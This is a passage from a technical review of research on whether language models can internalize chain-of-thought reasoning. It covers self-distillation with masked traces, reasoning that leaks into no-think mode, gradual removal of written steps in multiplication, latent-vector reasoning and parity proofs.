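On GSM8K, the fully masked student recovered about two thirds of the gain from thinking and wrote about an eighth as many tokens as the teacher. The larger Qwen3-8B recovered 87 percent of the gain. Full masking raised its score from 80.7 to 92.8 percent, compared with 94.6 for the teacher.

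But the answer to a GSM8K problem is a single number, and the student wrote 302 tokens. That is enough for a complete worked solution, and slightly more than the untrained model wrote. The student skips the long exploratory trace but can still write out the arithmetic, so its score is weak evidence of what the model can do in a single forward pass. Yu and colleagues' student, which had only 18 tokens, scored 7 percent on the same benchmark. The two models are years apart, so the difference in length can't explain the whole difference in accuracy.

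The gain also did not carry over to harder mathematics. On AIME 2025, thinking raised the score by 42 percentage points, and the fully masked student recovered none of that increase. MATH-500 is a poor test because the teacher scored only 1.7 points more than the untrained model.

On graph colouring, the fully masked student wrote 67 tokens, about the length of the list of colours, and did worse than the untrained model. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that full internalization isn't feasible on this task and that the student still needs some intermediate tokens. But part of the contrast with GSM8K may come from the response format. Full masking trains a student to write whatever the teacher writes after its thinking section. In the colouring example printed in the paper, this is only the list of colours. On GSM8K, the teacher's answer evidently includes some working, since the students' responses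 are far longer than a number.

A control experiment in the same paper further complicates the conclusion. Ordinary fine-tuning on the final colourings, with no trace, produced a student that solved 88.7 percent of the standard colouring problems in 68 tokens. It can't have memorized them, because there are about 1.7 trillion ways to place 18 edges among ten labelled vertices and the training set had 10,000 problems. But the same student solved only 11.4 percent of the harder random graphs and 26.2 percent of those with hubs. On GSM8K it wrote until it ran out of tokens and scored zero, while the fully masked student still scored 87.0 percent. The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuning ran for 30,000 steps at ten times the learning rate, while masked self-distillation ran for 200 steps. However, Kalwar and colleagues say their models had converged by then.

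The printed example suggests how a short answer can work. Its colouring matches the result of a simple greedy rule, which goes through the vertices in order and gives each the lowest-numbered colour that no earlier neighbour has. A model that lists the colours in order can apply this rule one vertex at a time, reading its earlier choices from its own output. Even the 68-token answer would then consist of ten small written steps. A greedy rule fails when an early choice uses up a colour that a later vertex needs, which may happen more often on the harder graphs. However, one example is weak evidence for how the model works.

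Partial masking gave the best results on graph colouring. The student with 70 percent of the trace masked beat its teacher by almost six points with about half the tokens, and by 34 and 26 points on the two harder sets. Kalwar and colleagues attribute the gains to the student's practice on its own attempts. But the unmasked student had the same kind of practice and gained less than four points on the harder sets, so most of the improvement must depend on the masking. Partial masking also helped Qwen3-8B, whose best partly masked students scored 98.5, 85.6 and 93.3 percent on the three colouring sets, compared with 95.5, 64.4 and 81.5 for the teacher. Token savings were much smaller on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Partly masked students matched the teacher's accuracy but saved only a few hundred tokens, and on puzzles with more numbers they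 wrote more than the teacher.

It is harder to tell whether these students had internalized the masked part of the trace. GPT-5-Mini, acting as a judge, found that 94 percent of responses from the student with 30 percent masked began abruptly, in mid-thought, as did all responses from the students with 50 or 70 percent masked and none of the teacher's. In the printed example at 70 percent, the student states colours for eight of the ten vertices almost immediately, and seven of these match its final answer. It spends the rest of the response checking them, so it appears to have saved some steps in this case. In the example at 50 percent, the student also starts in the middle but soon loses track, goes back to the first vertex, and writes out the work it was supposed to have internalized.

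A teacher that is given the solution may also train the student to reason worse. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation can shorten mathematical reasoning and lower its accuracy by up to 40 percent. They trace the damage to the loss of phrases that express uncertainty. A teacher with a lot of extra information rarely writes such phrases, so the student stops writing them too. This did little harm on problems like those in training, but on unfamiliar ones the student needed to recognize when it was uncertain and change its approach.

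### Reasoning that reappears in no-think mode

One of Kalwar and colleagues' results is difficult to explain as internalization. They tested Qwen3-8B students on graph colouring after the students had trained only on school word problems from GSM8K. The untrained model scored 33 percent in no-think mode, and the best student scored 87 percent, with responses of about 4,600 tokens. The student can't have internalized reasoning about graph colouring from GSM8K, because the dataset has no such problems. Training more likely taught it to write long reasoning again, even though its prompt marked the thinking as finished.

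To study this effect, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models in no-think mode on mathematics problems, with a reward based only on the final answer. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, they report testing the models on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43. The original model scored 0.74 in think mode, so someone who treated no-think mode as direct answering would conclude that training had recovered 46 percent of the benefit of reasoning.

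But over the same training run, the average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Words such as "wait" and "hmm", which suggest that a model is checking or revising its reasoning, rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. The two smaller models changed in the same direction. The original models in think mode wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per response, with 120 to 130 such words, so the trained models had moved only part of the way toward think mode.

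To measure the resemblance more exactly, Zhu and colleagues used the original model π_0 as a fixed judge. For each response y, they calculated

LLR(y) = (1/|y|) Σ_t [ log π_0(y_t | p_T, y_<t) − log π_0(y_t | p_N, y_<t) ]

where |y| is the length of the response in tokens, p_T is the question in think mode and p_N is the same question in no-think mode. A positive score means that the original model would have been more likely to write the response while thinking. Responses from the trained 8B model scored higher than the original's no-think responses in 94 percent of comparisons.

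Reinforcement learning might still have taught the models a new skill that only resembles think mode, so Zhu and colleagues intervened on the 8B model in several ways. In one, they exaggerated the weight change from training, replacing the trained weights W_0 + ΔW with W_0 + c·ΔW, where c is above 1. In up to 51 percent of responses, the exaggerated models wrote the marker that closes a thinking section, even though the prompt had already closed that section and the reward did not depend on the marker. The original model never wrote it in 1,260 no-think responses. The marker typically appeared 91 percent of the way through a response, almost exactly where it appears in think mode. Accuracy rose to 0.72 but did not exceed the original model's think-mode accuracy of 0.74.

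They also found the eight directions in activation space along which the two modes differ most. While the trained model wrote its responses, they replaced its activations along these directions with those of the original model reading the same text. Accuracy fell from 0.411 to 0.244. The original model scored 0.189, so the replacement removed 75 percent of the gain from training. It also shortened the responses from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. Replacing activations along the eight directions that capture the most variation in ordinary no-think activations removed 22 percent of the gain, and replacing them along eight random directions removed none. Conversely, giving the original model the trained model's activations along the first eight directions raised its accuracy by half as much as training had. Each condition had only 180 responses, so these percentages are rough, and the remaining quarter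 of the gain could include some new ability.

The switch between modes depended on a small part of the network. In no-think mode, a few attention heads attend to the empty thinking section in the prompt. When Zhu and colleagues blocked this attention in the 5 percent of heads that attended to the section most, the original 8B model's activations moved 78 percent of the way to think mode. Blocking it in random heads had almost no effect. The heads that accounted for most of the change from reinforcement learning were among the same 5 percent.

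The reward itself may cause the shift towards think mode. In samples from the original model, correct responses resembled think mode slightly more than wrong responses to the same question, so any training that favours correct responses also favours responses that resemble think mode. One training step with the real rewards moved the model towards think mode, but this did not happen when Zhu and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the responses to each question.

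Hybrid models reason in no-think mode even without further training. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 24 percent on AIME 2024 in no-think mode, using 4,062 tokens per response, and 63 percent in think mode, using 11,394. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a think mode, used only 1,729. A language model judge found implicit reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of no-think responses from three Qwen3 models. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes no-think mode as a softened form of thinking and proposes separating the two modes inside the network.

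*Thinking Leakage* (2026), a second study with a similar name, lists several cases in which other researchers had already noticed the effect. Some groups limited the length of no-think responses to suppress it, and one group that set no limit got no-think responses almost as long as those in think mode. Another group saw the longer reasoning as a benefit, because training seemed to have unlocked a latent ability. *Thinking Leakage* objects that this ability was already available in think mode. To measure the direct-answer frontier, then, an experimenter has to limit what the model writes, because a model in no-think mode may still write out its reasoning.

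### Thought-free inference

In *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that training on long traces teaches a model to reason internally. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 100,000 mathematics problems with full reasoning traces, then ran the models in no-think mode. The experiment is close to the missing test of whether training on written reasoning improves direct answers as a side effect. However, no-think mode empties only the thinking section, and everything the model writes after that counts as its answer, however long it is.

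The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores in percent, with average token counts in brackets. The last two columns give the share of think mode's advantage that training recovered and the share of think mode's extra tokens that the trained model used.

| Benchmark | No-think, before | No-think, after | Think mode | Gain recovered | Extra tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.9 (245) | 93.0 (241) | 94.2 (2,020) | 72% | none |
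| MATH-500 | 93.2 (1,096) | 96.6 (1,358) | 98.0 (4,894) | 71% | 7% |
| Olympiad problems | 65.5 (2,081) | 76.0 (3,134) | 81.4 (10,454) | 66% | 13% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 (3,581) | 76.6 (7,961) | 80.0 (13,173) | 89% | 46% |

Except on GSM8K, these are pass@k scores, which are lenient because they allow several attempts per question (16 on AIME, four on the other two). The gap is wider in the averages over single attempts, where Qwen3-4B trailed think mode by as much as 37 percent on the harder benchmarks.

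The AIME result looks like thinking leakage. Responses more than doubled in length, and the number of words such as "wait" and "check" rose from 4.6 to 34.4 per question, compared with 230 in think mode. The effect was even larger in Qwen3-14B, whose responses grew from 3,153 to 10,280 tokens, or 78 percent of their length in think mode. Its score rose from 56.6 to 86.6 percent.

When Wu and colleagues mixed ordinary no-think examples into the training data, Qwen3-8B's AIME responses shrank to 1,642 tokens and its score fell to 43.3 percent, below where it had started. Even when only 1 percent of the data was no-think examples, accuracy dropped noticeably on every benchmark. Wu and colleagues suggest that these examples made the model revert to a mode without reasoning. If the gain came from reasoning written in the response, it should disappear when responses become short, as it did. A model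 that had learned to reason internally shouldn't have needed the extra tokens.

On GSM8K, by contrast, accuracy rose by three points while responses stayed the same length. The traces seem to be responsible, since a model trained on the same data without them reached only 90.0 percent. But 241 tokens still leave plenty of room to work through a problem, so the model most likely learned to write better short solutions. It needs fewer attempts to reach a correct answer, but writes as many steps in each one. MATH-500 and the olympiad problems fall in between, with large gains for modest increases in length.

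### Keeping the output short

Some methods try only to shorten the reasoning. In *CRISP* (2026), the teacher is the same model with an added instruction to be concise, and the student learns to write equally concise traces without the instruction. The teacher periodically receives the student's current weights, so the next round starts with a more concise teacher. The teacher's traces become much shorter on easy problems, which gives the student a strong training signal. On hard problems, even the concise teacher needs long reasoning, so the signal is weak and the student keeps most of its steps.

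A study of long documents offers better evidence that a model can skip its written reasoning altogether. Veselka (2026), in *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding*, trained two models that read images of pages to answer questions about documents of up to several hundred pages. The training traces list the most relevant pages, in order of relevance, with the evidence found on each. A control token in the prompt tells the model to write such a trace before it answers. Veselka then added only a fraction of the training's effect to the original weights:

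θ_merged = θ_base + s · (θ_trained − θ_base)

This is the operation Zhu and colleagues used to exaggerate a change, but with s below 1. At s = 0.5, Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning for 77 percent of questions and averaged 1,637 tokens. At s = 0.25, it wrote out no reasoning and averaged 132 tokens, yet it scored 47.5 percent on MMLongBenchDoc, a benchmark of questions about long documents, compared with 47.6 percent at s = 0.5. Veselka checked that the reasoning had not moved into the response.

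The same model trained on identical answers without traces scored 43.0 percent. When Veselka removed the control token from the prompt, the score of the model trained with traces fell from 47.5 to 45.4 percent. The score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with traces fell from 55.8 to 52.4 percent, about the same as that of the version trained without them. Veselka argues from these results that the control token switches on a compressed form of the reasoning while the model answers, and that the traces did more than improve its training in general.

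The task probably makes it easier to skip written reasoning, because a model can compare many pages for relevance in parallel, much as it can score a response on several criteria at once, while the steps of an AIME solution depend on each other. The evidence is purely behavioural, since Veselka did not look for the selected pages in the model's activations. Stronger merging also lowered Mistral's scores on most of the other benchmarks, so the two versions differ in more than whether they write out their reasoning. A model without this damage that wrote its traces in full might have scored higher than either.

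## Multiplication: removing the written steps one at a time

Yu and colleagues removed a model's chain of thought in a single training stage, which failed completely on school word problems. Removing it gradually works much better, at least for multiplication. The model is trained with written steps but gives only the answer afterwards, an ability called implicit chain of thought. Multiplication is a good test because a program can calculate every intermediate result, so researchers know what to look for inside the trained network.

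### The calculation that moves into the layers

To work out 47 × 86 by hand, we multiply 47 by 6 to get 282, multiply 47 by 80 to get 3,760, and add the two to get 4,042. A model with a chain of thought writes out these steps. A network that gives only the answer still has to produce it digit by digit, so it helps to arrange the calculation by columns. Let a_i and b_j be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, describe column k as

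s_k = Σ_(i+j=k) a_i · b_j

ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1)

c_k = ĉ_k mod 10, r_k = ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋

Here s_k is the sum of the digit products in column k, and r_(k−1) is the carry from the column to its right. Their total is the running sum ĉ_k. Its last digit, c_k, goes into the answer, and the remaining digits, r_k, carry over to the next column.

| Column of 47 × 86 | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit | Carry out |
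|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 (tens) | 7×8 + 4×6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 4×8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 (thousands) | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The hundreds digit is 0 only because of the 8 carried from the tens, so it depends on the digit products in the tens column as well as those in its own column. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten digit products and the seventh on all 16. Without written steps, the network has to compute these products and pass the carries along in its activations.

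### Deleting the steps

An early method, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), tried to copy the reasoning from inside a network. A teacher model wrote out its steps, and a second network learned to predict the teacher's internal states from the question alone. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this with a simpler curriculum:

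1. The model trains on questions followed by all the written steps and the answer.
2. Training deletes the steps from the beginning, eight tokens per pass through the data. The model learns to write the steps that remain, then the answer.
3. Once no steps remain, the model trains to write the answer directly after the question.

If x is the question, z_1 to z_m are the tokens of the written steps, y is the answer and training has deleted s tokens so far, the loss is

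−log P(y, z_(s+1), …, z_m | x)

The model writes every number backwards, because carries move from right to left. The steps for 47 × 86 are "2 8 2 + 0 6 7 3", followed by the answer "2 4 0 4". After three deletions, the model has to start at the plus sign. It still needs 282 for the final sum, but can no longer write it down.

The training is fragile. Each deletion suddenly raises the loss, and even in a successful run, accuracy once fell to zero before recovering. Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer's stored statistics after each deletion. In about 2 percent of cases they also deleted extra tokens, to give the model some early training on the next stage. Training failed to converge when they deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of eight, and deleting from the end of the steps worked much worse than deleting from the beginning. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed,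 one succeeded and the other failed.

The table gives the percentage of products that were entirely correct. GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters and 12 layers, and MathGLM-2B has 2 billion parameters.

| Model and training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, written steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 Small, ordinary fine-tuning on answers | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
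| GPT-2 Small, 2023 method | 97 | 10 | – | – |
| GPT-2 Small, gradual deletion | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| MathGLM-2B, answers only | 95 | 90 | – | – |

For nine-digit numbers, direct answers were almost as accurate as written reasoning and came 11 times faster. The model can't have memorized the answers, because it trained on 808,000 examples and there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers. It also can't be doing the written steps one after another in its layers, because the steps took 246 tokens and the model has only 12 layers, so it must do much of the work in parallel.

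The lag returned at 11 digits. GPT-2 Small could not learn to multiply numbers this long without writing any steps, although a version that still wrote some of them was over 70 percent accurate at four times the speed of full reasoning. The number of layers may set this limit, but the cause is unclear because Deng and colleagues tried only one size of network at this length, and training was unstable even on shorter numbers.

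The curriculum recovered less of the benefit of reasoning on the word problems in GSM8K. Mistral 7B scored 38 percent after training on answers alone, 51 percent after gradual deletion and 68 percent with written steps, so gradual deletion recovered 43 percent of the gain from written steps. GPT-2 Small recovered 61 percent, but Phi-3, a stronger model with 3.8 billion parameters, recovered only about 7 percent. After gradual deletion, the models wrote only the answer, which took about two tokens. They did better than Yu and colleagues' student, which failed completely, but gradual deletion may not be the only reason. Deng and colleagues had 378,000 training problems, compared with 7,461 for Yu and colleagues, and their written steps were only about 20 tokens long.

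### Running sums that a probe can read

Bai and colleagues studied what the curriculum changes inside a network. They used the smallest model for which the curriculum worked, a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer, and trained it from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The internalized model got every test product right. An identical network trained only on answers got about 1 percent right, and so did a larger one with 12 layers. The two-layer network trained only on answers still predicted 81 percent of individual digits correctly. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest, but never the remaining four.

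For each column from 2 to 6, Bai and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the running sum ĉ_k. The probe is a single list of weights w_k, chosen so that

w_k · h ≈ ĉ_k

where h is the list of activations in the second layer, after its attention heads, at the point where the network predicts digit c_k. The probe's average error was much smaller in the internalized model than in the ordinary one. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* puts this more starkly, saying that the running sums could be decoded from one model and not from the other.

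Attention patterns show how the internalized model stores its intermediate work. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number, and the layer stores information about their product at the current position in the text. Heads in the second layer collect the products used to predict each answer digit. For the hundreds digit, for example, they read from the position of b_0, where the first layer has combined a_2 with b_0, and from the position of b_2, where it has combined a_1 with b_1 and a_0 with b_2. The ordinary network has no such structure. When Bai and colleagues changed single digits of the input, its predictions for the middle answer digits did not respond to some of the digits that determine the correct values.

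The training text listed the products of one full number and single digits of the other, along with their totals, but not these digit products and column sums. So the written steps helped the model find a different calculation that suits a two-layer network, rather than simply learn to do silently what it used to write.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the running sum was what the ordinary network lacked. They attached linear probes to two of its attention heads and trained the whole network, probes included, to make the running sum readable while it learned the answers:

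L = L_LM + λ · L_aux

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, L_aux is the probes' squared error, and λ sets the balance between them. With L_aux added, the two-layer network reached 99 percent accuracy when trained without any written steps.

This is the closest direct evidence that internalization can make intermediate results readable, but it covers only one tiny network, one task and numbers of one length. The comparison is also between a model that can multiply and one that can't, so it does not isolate the effect of the written steps. The probes read each running sum as the network is about to output the matching digit, after it has written the lower ones, so they don't reveal the result in advance. Bai and colleagues also knew which sum to look for, which a supervisor of a less familiar calculation would not.

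### A readable carry without written steps

Networks can develop a readable carry even if they never see written steps. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on answers alone, varying only whether spaces separated the digits. The model got 89 percent of four-digit products right with spaces and 1 percent without. Two more runs with spaces reached 80 and 78 percent, but they ran the format without spaces only once. The model wrote the leading digit of the answer first, which is the harder order because it has to anticipate carries from columns it has not written yet.

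Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the network can use a space to prepare the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. At the space before each digit, the activations form a ring, and the angle around the ring corresponds to the carry into that column. To check that the network uses this state, they paired problems that had different carries but nearly always the same column sum, and copied the activations at that space alone from one problem to the other. For one of the middle columns, copying after the third, fourth and fifth layers changed the answer digit to match the new carry in 46, 67 and 84 percent of cases, respectively. In some other columns, the carry first appeared at the space before the neighbouring digit. Because the column sums matched, the copied state may hold the whole running sum, which Bai and colleagues probed, and not just the carry.

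The ordinary network therefore failed in the earlier experiment more because of its format and training than because of any basic inability of transformers to learn carries from answers. An intermediate result also seems to be readable because the network computes it, whether or not it learned to do so from written steps. Neither finding necessarily extends to large pretrained models. Satariyan and colleagues cite studies in which such models did arithmetic using rules of thumb for particular ranges of inputs, without an explicit carry.

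### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models reason without writing anything before they answer. Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, feeds the last layer's activations straight back in as the next input instead of turning them into a token. Each of these vectors, called a continuous thought, doesn't have to stand for a single word, so in principle it could represent several possible next steps at once. Training replaces written steps with continuous thoughts in stages, much like Deng and colleagues' curriculum. The model writes less, but it still needs a forward pass for every thought, so its answers are not direct answers.

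CODI, a related method, uses a fixed number of continuous thoughts from the start. It uses self-distillation, with the same model as teacher and student. The teacher learns to write out its reasoning, and the student learns to match the teacher's activations just before the answer. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a training signal for each hidden step, which Coconut and CODI lack.

To find out whether CODI works through a problem step by step, Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer model on calculations of the form

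s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50), with s_1 = x_1

For the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the states are 3, 22 and 39. The model has to work out 22, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. On these two-step problems, a linear probe could read the middle state almost perfectly from each of the six continuous thoughts. Liang and Pan then changed the second input and copied activations from the original problem into the run on the changed one. Copying them at the marker that opens the hidden reasoning fully restored the correct answer. Copying them at the first thought restored about 80 percent of answers, and at the second, in the earlier layers, about 70 percent. From the third thought on, copying had no effect, although the probe could still read the middle state there.

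With three steps, both of CODI's intermediate states were readable, but with four or more, only the last one or two were. The arithmetic seems to explain this. If an input is 10, the earlier states 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the difference between them disappears. After a few such steps, the early inputs no longer affect the answer, and the model can work from the last few alone. With a prime modulus, every nonzero input keeps different states distinct, so the whole history matters. In that case, accuracy fell and the readable intermediate states mostly disappeared. CODI thus followed short chains faithfully and shortened longer ones when the task allowed it, but did badly when the whole history mattered.

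Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, looked for shortcuts at successive stages of training. They used ProsQA, a set of puzzles in which a model follows a chain of statements to decide which of two options it leads to. They edited the statements in 405 puzzles so that the other option became correct, then counted how often a model switched to the new answer on puzzles it had originally answered correctly. GPT-2 Small switched in 72.5 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, 16.6 percent with Coconut, 3.8 percent with CODI and 0.3 percent when trained on answers alone.

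During two stages of Coconut's curriculum, accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8 to 90.6 percent while the switching rate fell from 69.5 to 28.3 percent, so the model followed the chain less even as its accuracy improved. Unfamiliar wording does not explain this, because late in training accuracy was still 96.8 percent after edits that left the answer unchanged, but 20.9 percent after edits that changed it. A training signal for each hidden step made the model more responsive to edits.

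The shortcut depended on the form of the question. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of GSM8K problems, one offering two possible answers and one requiring a number. As training went on, replacing the continuous thoughts with noise affected fewer answers in the two-option version but more in the numeric version. Coconut beat written reasoning only in the two-option version, where it had come to depend less on its continuous thoughts.

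*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) found that the content of a chess model's thoughts hardly mattered. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B with a Coconut-style curriculum and then with reinforcement learning, which raised its share of legal moves from 48 to 61 percent. Replacing the thoughts with random noise, or with the same fixed vector for every position, left performance unchanged. Removing the thoughts reduced performance only slightly. Performance collapsed only when they were replaced with zeros, an input the network had never received in training.

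Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement lies mainly in the weights, and that the model does not use its thoughts as a scratchpad. If so, training has in a sense saved steps, because the model plays almost as well without its hidden ones. However, he did not use reinforcement learning to train a comparison model that moves without reasoning, so the continuous thoughts may have contributed nothing even during training. Legality is also a weak test of reasoning, since a player can check it without looking ahead, and the quality of the moves did not improve. The study has a single author and uses a single base model.

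### Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

A shortcut can give the right answers on familiar inputs and fail elsewhere. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured this with simple machines that update a state after each input. One kind adds each new number to a total and keeps the remainder after division by n, as in the weekday puzzle, where n = 7. They first trained transformers to write the state after each of up to 25 inputs, then trained them with fewer and fewer of these states.

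As the models internalized more steps, they became less accurate on sequences whose inputs added up to unusual totals, even though the rule was the same. A model that writes every state only has to apply one simple rule repeatedly, and that rule works for any total. A model without written states has to combine many inputs in a few layers, and what it learns can depend on patterns in the training data. In line with this, wide networks internalized the steps more successfully than deep ones of equal size, which is the opposite of what we would expect if each written step moved into a layer of its own. Counters with a prime n were the hardest to internalize, much like CODI's calculations. (Tsilivis and colleagues and *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also prove that internalization can succeed for parity, the question of whether a count is odd or even.)

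Deng and colleagues trained and tested each model on numbers of one length, so their multiplication results do not test this kind of generalization. Internalization can also damage abilities unrelated to the training task, since most methods change the weights of the whole model. *INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the language model unchanged and training a separate small network to supply it with 16 hidden vectors. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on GSM8K from 75.8 to 79.3 percent and also improved its accuracy on other mathematics benchmarks. But the vectors replace only the opening steps of the reasoning, and the model still writes out the rest.

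The best generalization to longer numbers comes from a network that keeps its steps. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication looks hard because researchers present it as a line of text. He arranged the digit products in a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on binary numbers of two to six digits, the network made no mistakes in his tests on 4,096-digit numbers. Transformers that had learned the same update perfectly in training fell to zero accuracy on longer numbers. Wei's network avoids long-range connections by applying its rule repeatedly, 4,106 times for the longest numbers. It therefore relies on the sequential work that internalization tries to remove.

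## Parity and serial problems: what a fixed number of layers can compute

A network's failure to learn multiplication without written steps could mean that its layers can't do the calculation or that training didn't find the right weights. Mathematical results on simpler tasks separate these explanations. For a task called parity, researchers have proved that gradually removing the written steps during training works where training on answers alone fails. For some other tasks, no training method can work with a fixed number of layers once the input is long enough, if certain widely held but unproved assumptions are true.

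### Seven products in three layers

In k-parity, the input is a list of n bits, each +1 or −1. Only k of the positions matter, and the model does not know which. The answer is the product of the bits at those positions:

y = Π_(j∈S) b_j

Here S is the secret set of k positions and b_j is the bit at position j. The product is −1 if an odd number of the bits at those k positions are −1, and +1 otherwise.

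Suppose k = 8 and the bits at the secret positions are +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1 and +1. Multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs until one number remains, gives a tree with seven products.

| Level | Products | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+1)(−1), (−1)(−1), (+1)(+1), (−1)(+1) | −1, +1, +1, −1 |
| 2 | (−1)(+1), (+1)(−1) | −1, −1 |
| 3 | (−1)(−1) | +1 |

A model that reasons in writing produces these seven results one after another. A network with three layers can produce four in its first layer, two in its second and the answer in its third. For k bits, the tree has k − 1 products on log₂ k levels, so a parity of 1,024 bits takes 1,023 written results but only ten layers.

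Finding the secret positions is harder than multiplying the bits. A network that has found seven of the eight positions still gets only half of the answers right, because the missing bit is as likely to be −1 as +1. Training makes small changes that reduce the error, but here a nearly correct solution has no lower error than a random one.

### Learning parity one level at a time

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that gradual removal of the written steps gets around this difficulty. Removing one product at a time, in the manner of Deng and colleagues' curriculum, would take k − 1 stages. Huang and colleagues remove a whole level of the tree at once and put zeros in its place, so they need only log₂ k stages. With k = 8, there are three:

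1. The training data show all seven products, and the first layer learns which two bits go into each product on level 1.
2. Zeros replace the four products on level 1. The second layer learns to combine the values that the first layer now computes.
3. Zeros also replace the two products on level 2, and the third layer learns to produce the answer.

The theorem covers networks with log₂ k layers, where k grows in proportion to n. Each stage needs somewhat more than n² examples and a single training step. With high probability, the trained network then gives the answer in one forward pass, and its error shrinks towards zero as n grows.

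Without the intermediate products, gradient training with polynomially many examples and steps (numbers that grow no faster than a fixed power of n) does hardly better than a model that always outputs 0, according to an earlier theorem by Kim and Suzuki. The theorem assumes slightly inaccurate gradients and applies only to gradient training. Other methods can still work. For example, Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve linear equations, easily finds the secret positions if the labels contain no errors.

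Huang and colleagues also trained a four-layer network on 30 bits with 16 secret positions, which gives about 145 million possible sets of positions. The loss jumped at the start of each new stage and fell back to nearly zero. After four stages of 500 steps each, the network answered every held-out example correctly. In each layer, attention settled almost entirely on the two values that each product needs, so in this case the written levels moved into successive layers.

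The network in the proof is much simpler than a language model, and its design suits the task:

- Training changes only the attention weights, which depend on position alone. A fixed function replaces the usual feed-forward layers. In the experiment it is φ(t) = −cos(πt), which turns the average of two bits into their product: an average of +1 or −1 gives +1, and an average of 0 gives −1.
- A special attention mask lets each product draw only on lower levels of the tree.
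- Gated connections, fixed in advance, let each layer write only on its own level. Without them, an untrained layer would average many random bits to about 0, which φ turns into −1, and almost every position would end up with the same value.
- The input includes k − 1 padding positions that serve as scratch space, one for each product. The network still processes them all in a single pass.
- After every step, training rounds the attention weights to whole numbers, which stops later stages from disturbing finished layers.

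The network therefore starts with the multiplication rule and the levels of the tree, and only has to learn which values belong together. Training on answers alone fails at this part, so the theorem does isolate a real benefit of written steps. To use the method on a language model, someone would have to sort a chain of thought into levels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult without parity's clear hierarchy.

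Parity needs only one layer, rather than three. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a one-layer network that removes the written products one at a time. Their network adds up the bits at the secret positions, written as 0 and 1, and a fixed function determines whether the total is odd or even. The right weights therefore exist, but direct training fails to find them.

They also tested an ordinary two-layer network on 25 bits with 12 secret positions and 10 percent of the labels wrong. Direct training failed, but gradual removal succeeded, and so did training on a mixture of all the stages. On the counting machines described earlier, training on a similar mixture, with a hint about how long the answer should be, could produce a single model that either answered directly or wrote out every state. A model seems to need to see both long and short versions of the reasoning, but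 not necessarily in a fixed order.

### Why a single pass is shallow

Circuit theory gives the opposite kind of result. A circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that operate on bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds to the time a calculation takes when gates work in parallel wherever possible. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with majority gates can solve using a fixed depth for all input lengths and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length.

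Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Each layer does its arithmetic for all positions at once, and a few levels of gates can reproduce it. A 30-layer model therefore corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth, whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 100,000. The proof allows numerical precision to grow slowly with input length, and *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision. Merrill and Sabharwal call this a tradeoff because the parallel design that makes transformers efficient to train also limits how many consecutive steps they can take.

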